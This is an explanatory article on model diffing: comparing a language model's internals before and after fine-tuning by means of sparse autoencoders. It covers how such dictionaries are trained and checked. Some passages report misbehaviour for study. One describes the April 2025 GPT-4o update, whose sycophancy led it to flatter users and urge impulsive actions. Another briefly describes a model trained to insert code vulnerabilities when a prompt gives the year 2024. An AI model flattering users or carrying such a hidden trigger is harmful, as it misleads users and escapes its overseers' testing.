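# Using sparse autoencoder features to see what fine-tuning changes in a language model

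## What fine-tuning does, and why outputs do not show all of it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on far less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests or picks up a specialist skill. Developers mostly judge the result by scoring what the model writes, but they can also compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. One tool for this comparison is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of features, many of which a person can name (such as "written in French" or "flattery").

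Researchers call comparing a model before and after fine-tuning "model diffing". Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give the main reason for optimism about it in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. Fine-tuning uses much less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the difference between the two models should be easier to understand than either model as a whole.

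### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. If $h_0$ is a token's starting vector, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

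$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the attention part and the MLP in layer $k$. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In a model with thirty layers, a prompt of a thousand tokens produces thirty thousand of these unlabeled vectors in the residual stream.

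### Two stages of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, as *Value Drifts* (2025) notes. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable, by maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The model learns to imitate these responses, but the objective contains no information about which other responses would have been worse.

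Preference optimisation supplies that comparison. The typical training example is a prompt with two responses, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and the rater may be a person or another model. Most methods assume that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) compares the main algorithms, six of which recur in research on what preference training changes:

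- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) first trains a separate reward model on the preferences, then has the language model write new responses and pushes it towards the ones that score well, with a penalty for straying from the starting model.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on the stored pairs directly, raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one, as measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
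- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the frozen copy and asks that the chosen response beat the rejected one by a set margin in average log-probability per token.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable on each response, and can weigh the two kinds unequally.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges supervised fine-tuning and a preference penalty into a single stage, also without a frozen copy.
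- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward, which spares it the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well a response should do.

The mathematics of DPO is worth a closer look, because it shows why nobody can simply read off what such training rewards. Suppose a model maximises a reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the optimum the reward satisfies

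$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. A preference between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

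with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward has not gone away. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference now acts as an implicit reward model. With PPO a developer can at least feed test sentences to the reward model and look at the scores. With DPO the only record of the reward is the gap between two language models.

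Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction for each targeted matrix. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. For example, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied LoRA at rank 16 to the attention matrices, so each correction can change a matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions.

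### Concepts as directions

To say what fine-tuning changed, one needs units to count in. Most of the work with SAEs assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, add an argument from how networks compute. The bulk of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a fixed direction, and cannot do so if the network stores it in some more tangled way. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

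$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present.

Researchers have since detected many concepts with simple linear classifiers and changed models' behaviour by adding a single direction to the residual stream. But the linear assumption does not always hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treats linearity as a useful approximation for some settings.

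Most concepts do not have their own neuron (a single coordinate inside an MLP). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. When features are packed this way, activating one makes the others look slightly active too, but this interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the tradeoff in a network that has to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always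 active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon.

Researchers have not settled how much superposition contributes to neurons with mixed meanings in large models. Bricken and colleagues give an example of such a neuron without superposition. Suppose there are four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens when A is absent, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss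 falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler cause, which is that even orthogonal features produce neurons with mixed meanings if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful. This is a stronger reason to study directions than superposition is, and it holds even if superposition turns out to be overrated. But the usual SAE setup, which searches for many more directions than the stream has dimensions, does depend on superposition.

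### What changed, and what the training rewarded

Features can help show what changed inside the model and what the training objective rewarded in practice. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company wants a more honest model and asks raters to choose the more honest response from each pair. The raters cannot check every fact, and they also like tidy lists. If the more honest response wins 60% of the pairs and the tidier response wins 80%, training on these choices rewards tidy formatting more than honesty. A model could agree with the raters 80% of the time by learning only to prefer tidy formatting. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two Gemma models.

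Comparing this imaginary model's features before and after training would probably show that features for list markup had grown stronger. A cookery feature may also have grown stronger because many of the prompts asked for recipes, even though it never helped the model win a comparison. An honesty feature may not have changed, either because the objective barely rewarded honesty or because the starting model already answered those prompts honestly. A list of changed features is therefore only weak evidence of what the objective rewarded until someone undoes a change and checks whether the training loss gets worse.

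Scores on the model's outputs do not settle either question. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give the same answers to every test item while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT with a training side effect that OpenAI had not caught in output tests. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day.

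According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so this explanation remains its own interpretation.

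Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

Those A/B results deserved less trust than they got. The tests used thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences to measure whether people were pleased. The new reward signal had trained the model to do well on very nearly the same thing, so good results were to be expected.

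The flattery was visible in the outputs, and a test for sycophancy would probably have found it before launch, but OpenAI had not thought to make that test a condition of release. Other side effects are harder to detect from outputs. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tries 2024 would find nothing wrong.

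Comparing features is attractive because the search starts from those that changed most, so nobody has to guess the side effect in advance. At the start of their post, Dumas and colleagues ask whether this would have worked on GPT-4o and answer "Maybe". Their own experiments are on Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model. OpenAI does not mention comparing the two versions' internals in its account.

In practice the work goes roughly in this order:

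1. Choose or train a dictionary, which is the whole set of features that an SAE has learned.
2. Check that the dictionary still describes the fine-tuned model's activations well.
3. Run both models on the same text and rank the features by how much their strength changed.
4. Strengthen or remove the top-ranked features while the model runs, to find out which ones affect its behaviour.
5. Look for changes that the dictionary has no feature for.
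6. Infer from the changes that pass these tests what the training rewarded.

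## Choosing or training the sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into a much longer list $f$ of $m$ feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

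ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant added to every reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make this loss small on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths, weighted by $\alpha$. The features are whatever directions let the SAE rebuild activations accurately while keeping that sum small, and training finds them without a list of concepts.

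Halving a feature's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder direction halves that feature's penalty and leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, so training can lower the loss without improving the dictionary. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this: hold every decoder direction at length 1, or multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Anyone who compares strengths across features should check which method the dictionary uses, because with the second, a raw strength of 3 can contribute different amounts to $\hat{x}$ for different features.

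### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The third feature alone can reconstruct the activation $(1.2,1.6)$ exactly at strength 2. The first two features together can also reconstruct it exactly, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. Training favours the single feature because the penalty on the sum of strengths is lower.

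This calculation doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation. Suppose $(1,0)$ stands for French, $(0,1)$ for legal language, and French contracts are common in the training text. The diagonal feature then means "French contract", and it has a lower sparsity penalty even if the model stores and uses the two concepts separately. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's current set of open SAEs, lists this as an open problem, since toy models have produced such spurious combinations but nobody knows how common they are in real dictionaries.

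The choice of dictionary also affects how a change from fine-tuning appears. If fine-tuning moves the activation from $(1.2,1.6)$ to $(1.8,2.4)$, this dictionary shows one feature rising from 2 to 3, while a dictionary without the diagonal direction shows the same change as two features rising, by 0.6 and 0.8.

### What the newer variants change

The penalty on strengths makes the SAE underestimate them. In the example, if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and only the diagonal feature is active, the loss at strength $s$ is $(2-s)^2 + 0.2s$, which is smallest at $s = 1.9$ instead of $s = 2$.

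A plain ReLU also ties the question of whether a feature is on to the estimate of how strong it is. Suppose the diagonal feature's encoder weights equal its direction. On $(0,1.6)$, which contains legal language and no French, the encoder computes $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$, a false alarm. A bias of −1.28 silences it, but the same bias cuts the correct reading of 2 on $(1.2,1.6)$ to 0.72. Three newer designs avoid this:

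- TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. With $k=1$ and encoder weights equal to the directions, it keeps the right feature on both activations. The fixed number of places is awkward in a before-and-after comparison, since a feature that fine-tuning strengthens can push another one out of the top $k$. The second feature then appears to vanish although nothing happened along its direction.
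- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Which features survive on a token then depends partly on the other tokens in the batch, unless the researcher switches to a fixed threshold after training.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, passes strengths above it unchanged and zeroes the rest. A threshold of 1.5 would remove the false 1.28 and keep the true 2. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. But a feature that moves from 1.49 to 1.51 jumps from 0 to 1.51, so a tiny change in the model can look like the arrival of a concept.

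In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that a TopK SAE trained on GPT-2 explained 86.2% of the variance in the activations with 32 active features per token. A ReLU SAE explained slightly less with 91 active features per token.

### From a one-layer model to open suites

The ReLU design with a penalty on feature strengths comes from two 2023 papers, one by Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer model and one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) addressed the worry that the method would not scale by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in code and sycophancy. Many responded to the same concept in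 several languages, and some responded to images although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model can have a feature for lying without telling any lies.

Outside researchers cannot inspect a proprietary model's activations, so most of them work with SAEs for open models. Google released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 in 2024, and Llama Scope followed for Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, hoping that researchers would use it to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models came out in 2026. One is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which is for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and says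 the weights will be released "in the coming months".

| Suite | Models | Training text | Type | Features | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | pretraining text, then chat for the instruction-tuned models | JumpReLU | 16k to 1M | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, all base except one | pretraining text | TopK | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 |
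| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | educational web pages | JumpReLU | 16k and 65k (for 1.7B) | 80 or 160 (for 1.7B) |

For a study of fine-tuning, Gemma Scope 2 is the most convenient of the three, because every SAE for a base model has a counterpart for the instruction-tuned model. Researchers studying a model without a suite have to train their own SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 SAEs on a billion tokens, and He and colleagues used 14 data-centre GPUs for their suite.

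### Layer, width, L0 and text

An activation at layer $\ell$ depends on the text and on the weights of the layers up to $\ell$. If fine-tuning alters only later layers, an SAE at layer $\ell$ will show no difference on the same text, which is a reason to choose a late layer. Templeton and colleagues, however, chose the middle of the model because they expected the most abstract features there, and a study of flattery or deception needs abstract features.

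*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs before and after, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. With the 262k-feature SAEs, the cosine similarity between feature strengths before and after training on logical inference was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22. The raw activations barely changed, with similarities of 0.996, 0.992 and 0.960. Layer 22 also changed most on the other three tasks.

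Chopra takes the gap between the raw activations and the features as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the activation space. JumpReLU thresholds alone could produce some of that gap, because a small movement in the activations can switch a feature on or off. Moving the activations as far as fine-tuning does, but in random directions, would show how much. The larger shift at layer 22 is partly expected, because the residual stream carries every earlier layer's changes forward. Still, a study at layer 7 alone would have missed most of the effect. Gemma Scope 2 offers its widest choice of SAEs at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, and sampling several of them takes little extra work.

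Width, the number of features in the dictionary, affects how specific each feature is. A broad feature in a narrow dictionary often splits into several specific ones in a wider dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary that is too narrow or too wide can hide a change. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model apologise more and hedge less. A broad "politeness" feature might average the two and stay flat, while a very wide dictionary might spread the extra apologies over twenty features, none of which ranks high. Wide dictionaries also waste capacity on "dead" features, which never fire. About 2% of the features were dead in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 65% in the 34-million-feature one.

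A related fault is feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L, which can fail to fire on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature already covers that token. The general feature's average strength is then too low, and a shift in that average is hard to interpret. Gemma Scope 2 uses a form of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. This method trains the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which favours general features at the front.

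A low L0 gives a short, readable list of active features for each token but a larger reconstruction error. He et al. compared L0 values of 80 and 160 on Qwen3 1.7B and found little difference in the variance explained, but the higher value generally preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced its activations with reconstructions. For work on behavioural traits, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262k features and an L0 of about 30 to 60. These settings are also a sensible default for comparing the models before and after fine-tuning, with the comparison repeated on a narrower dictionary as a check.

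The training text deserves as much thought, and the label "instruct SAE" can be misleading because it doesn't specify that text. For example, He and colleagues took activations from instruction-tuned models running on educational web pages. McDougall and colleagues instead used the instruction-tuned models' own responses to user prompts from public chat datasets. An SAE trained on little dialogue may have no feature for the opening of a refusal, because those tokens add almost nothing to its average loss, and this is a serious gap when the fine-tuning under study concerns refusals.

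McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the weights of the pretraining SAE, so its features remain comparable with the originals. An SAE trained only on the starting model may no longer fit after fine-tuning, and this has to be measured separately.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The usual measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained:

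$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always answering with the average. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

In a comparison the error matters more than these figures suggest. Write $x'$, $f'$ and $e'$ for the fine-tuned model's values on the same token, with the same SAE. Then

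$$x' - x = \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i + (e' - e).$$

A ranking of features uses only the sum and discards $e' - e$. The cosine similarity of 0.96 at Chopra's layer 22 means that, for two vectors of equal length, the squared difference between them is 8% of their squared length. A good TopK dictionary on GPT-2 leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained. The comparison is rough because the percentages have different baselines and come from different models, but it shows that the part an SAE misses can be as large as the whole effect of fine-tuning. Much of the error may cancel in the subtraction, which a researcher can check by measuring what share of $x'-x$ the features account for.

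Squared error also doesn't measure importance. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the loss, even if it triggers dangerous behaviour. McDougall and colleagues say that SAEs miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and that measuring how much this matters is an open problem. One partial test is to replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model's next-token predictions become. For a few of their SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short final round of training that directly penalises changes in these predictions.

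### How features get their names

A new feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To test the description, they often give it to a model along with new passages, only some of which activate the feature, and ask the model to pick those out.

Descriptions of SAE features are useful but often vague. Paulo and Belrose scored descriptions for SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using 100 passages of each kind per feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and only a quarter of the features scored above 0.8.

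A feature's name also describes its strong activations better than its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about a thousand activations for each of four easily interpreted features. Strong activations nearly always matched the feature's description, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A before-and-after comparison usually averages over all activations, so a feature can rise in the ranking because of weak activations that its name doesn't describe.

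A good score does not guarantee that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and descriptions of those features could still score well. Nor does it guarantee that the feature affects the output as its description suggests. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added features' directions to the running activations of Pythia 70M and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text moved towards the named concept. With an ordinary TopK SAE, the text did so in 57 of 900 trials, and the correlation between a description's score and steering success was only 0.06. The success rate may not carry over to larger models, since Pythia 70M is tiny and they used one fixed steering strength. The weak correlation is still a good reason not to treat a label such as "flattery"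 as a finding about behaviour.

Errors from automatic labelling can also accumulate. Chopra took machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into seven categories such as "safety" and "code", so his percentages depend on the accuracy of both the descriptions and the sorting. For a short list of features, it is better to read a random sample of the passages where each one fires in each model, because fine-tuning may have made a feature fire in contexts its description doesn't cover.

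### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, and the random seed affects which features the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Some of the unshared features had excellent descriptions. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, but it had no close counterpart in the other SAE.

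When comparing a starting model with its fine-tuned version, it is safer to run both through a single SAE, or to start the second SAE from the weights of the first, than to train a separate SAE on each with different random seeds. If SAEs trained with different seeds share 30% of their features, 70% of the second dictionary would look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked more closely at which features recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They matched on the decoder alone, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features:

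| SAE type | L0 | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty on strengths | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The old ReLU design gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise, though the comparison covers only one layer of one small model. More training helps, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

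The unstable features seem to matter less. They fire less often, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction far less than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many. Their descriptions more often mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The unstable features of different runs lie in nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, but each run divides that region into different features. When an unstable feature tops a ranking, the change in that region may well be real, but the particular feature and its name depend partly on the random seed.

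Checking whether features are stable normally requires training several SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single one. On Pythia 70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. A simple classifier using six statistics from one run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time at $k=64$, against 61% for firing frequency alone. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more reproducible, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected.

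Several groups have tried to fix the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, kept the features most likely to recur and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary was more stable and reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one, but the method requires extra training runs. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which raised the share of live features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35% and roughly doubled the steering success rate. The penalty also killed about 90% of the features in the SAE they used for steering, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 live. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

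Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training looks more promising for wide dictionaries. It keeps each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction aligned by forcing their inner product to equal 1. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this nearly eliminated dead features, generally improved reconstruction and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. They have not tested it on larger models. They also argue that an earlier remedy, Archetypal SAEs, appeared stable only because its runs shared a starting point.

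None of these fixes helps with an already released SAE. But Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with additional seeds for one combination of width and L0 at each of its four main depths, so a researcher can repeat a ranking with those SAEs and see which of the top features appear again.

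## Checking that the dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations of one particular model. Fine-tuning can change those activations in ways that make the SAE reconstruct them badly, and a ranking of changed features would then partly reflect the SAE's errors. The usual check is to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations with the starting model's SAE and measure how much higher the FVU is than for the starting model.

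Both models need to be run on the same text. Suppose the FVU is 0.12 for the starting model on web pages and 0.20 for the fine-tuned model on chats. The rise could come from the fine-tuning or from the chats, since this SAE might reconstruct activations on chats badly for any model. Running the starting model on the chats separates the two effects. If its FVU there is 0.18, the change of text accounts for 0.06 of the rise and the fine-tuning for 0.02.

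The overall FVU can also be low even when the dictionary fits poorly on the tokens that matter most. If the FVU is 0.6 on the 1% of tokens where a model begins a refusal and 0.10 everywhere else, the overall figure is only about 0.105, assuming similar variance in both groups. A study of refusals should therefore compute the FVU separately for those tokens.

### The first transfer results

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of several models, then swapped them. When they replaced the Mistral 7B chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions, the base SAE harmed next-token predictions barely more than the chat SAE did, although it used more features per token. They found similar results on Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

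The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B. The weights of its base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount, which Kissane and colleagues think explains the failure. Comparing the weights takes little work, so it is a good way to check for this problem before running an SAE.

The SAEs also failed on a few activations with unusually large norms (lengths). These were less than 1% of all activations and mostly came from newlines or the special token that marks the start of a text. Errors on these tokens spread to later ones, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of most of their measurements. Newlines need care in a study of chat models because a chat template often ends with one, just before the model's answer.

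Repairing the base SAE for Mistral 7B took further training on only 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million tokens for an SAE trained from scratch. The repaired SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well, used fewer features per token and no longer needed the exclusions. The activations came from running the chat model on the Pile, a general collection of documents, rather than on chat conversations. The study did not test whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret.

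### Six models at three depths

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each base model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

Moving from pretraining text to chats raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%. The paper does not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If the FVU starts at 0.20, a relative increase of 3% gives 0.206, while an increase of three percentage points gives 0.23. In either case, the change of text raised the FVU more than the change of model did.

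The SAEs for Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing. Galichin and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's pretraining data already contained many conversations. They also trained SAEs on the chat models with chat text. The transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than these chat SAEs, even though the chat SAEs had seen only a quarter as many tokens. For a study of chat behaviour, the SAE's training text is therefore worth changing first.

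### What a low FVU can miss

A dictionary can keep fitting after a drastic change to the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model, in which some of the weights are set to zero. After a pruning method called Wanda removed half of the weights, the FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised the FVU to 0.077, which would still be a good score for many SAEs, but L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Since the FVU can still look good when more than half of the usual feature activity has disappeared, it makes sense to report L0 next to it.

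A dictionary can also fail this check outright. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Standard fine-tuning pushed the FVU above 1 and removed about 80% of the feature overlap with the original model. Adding a penalty that limited how much the model changed kept the FVU low.

Training the SAE further can bring the FVU back down without making individual features useful again. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text the model had generated in the previous round. A control version of each model received the same amount of training on real text. The original SAE fitted the models trained on synthetic text worse and worse relative to the controls, but training the SAE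 further closed most of the gap.

They then trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the SAE features. On Pythia 160M, classifiers that used all the features recovered, but those that used only the few best features stayed worse than the control. The information was still there but had spread over more features. Results on Gemma 2 2B varied by layer and measure. This training was also much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth round, the Pythia model's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times the control's.

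Gupte and colleagues explain how reconstruction and usefulness can come apart with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and allows negative strengths. Let the columns of $W$ be directions of length 1 at right angles, so that the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^\top x$. Rotate the directions among themselves with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, and the reconstruction stays the same:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top.$$

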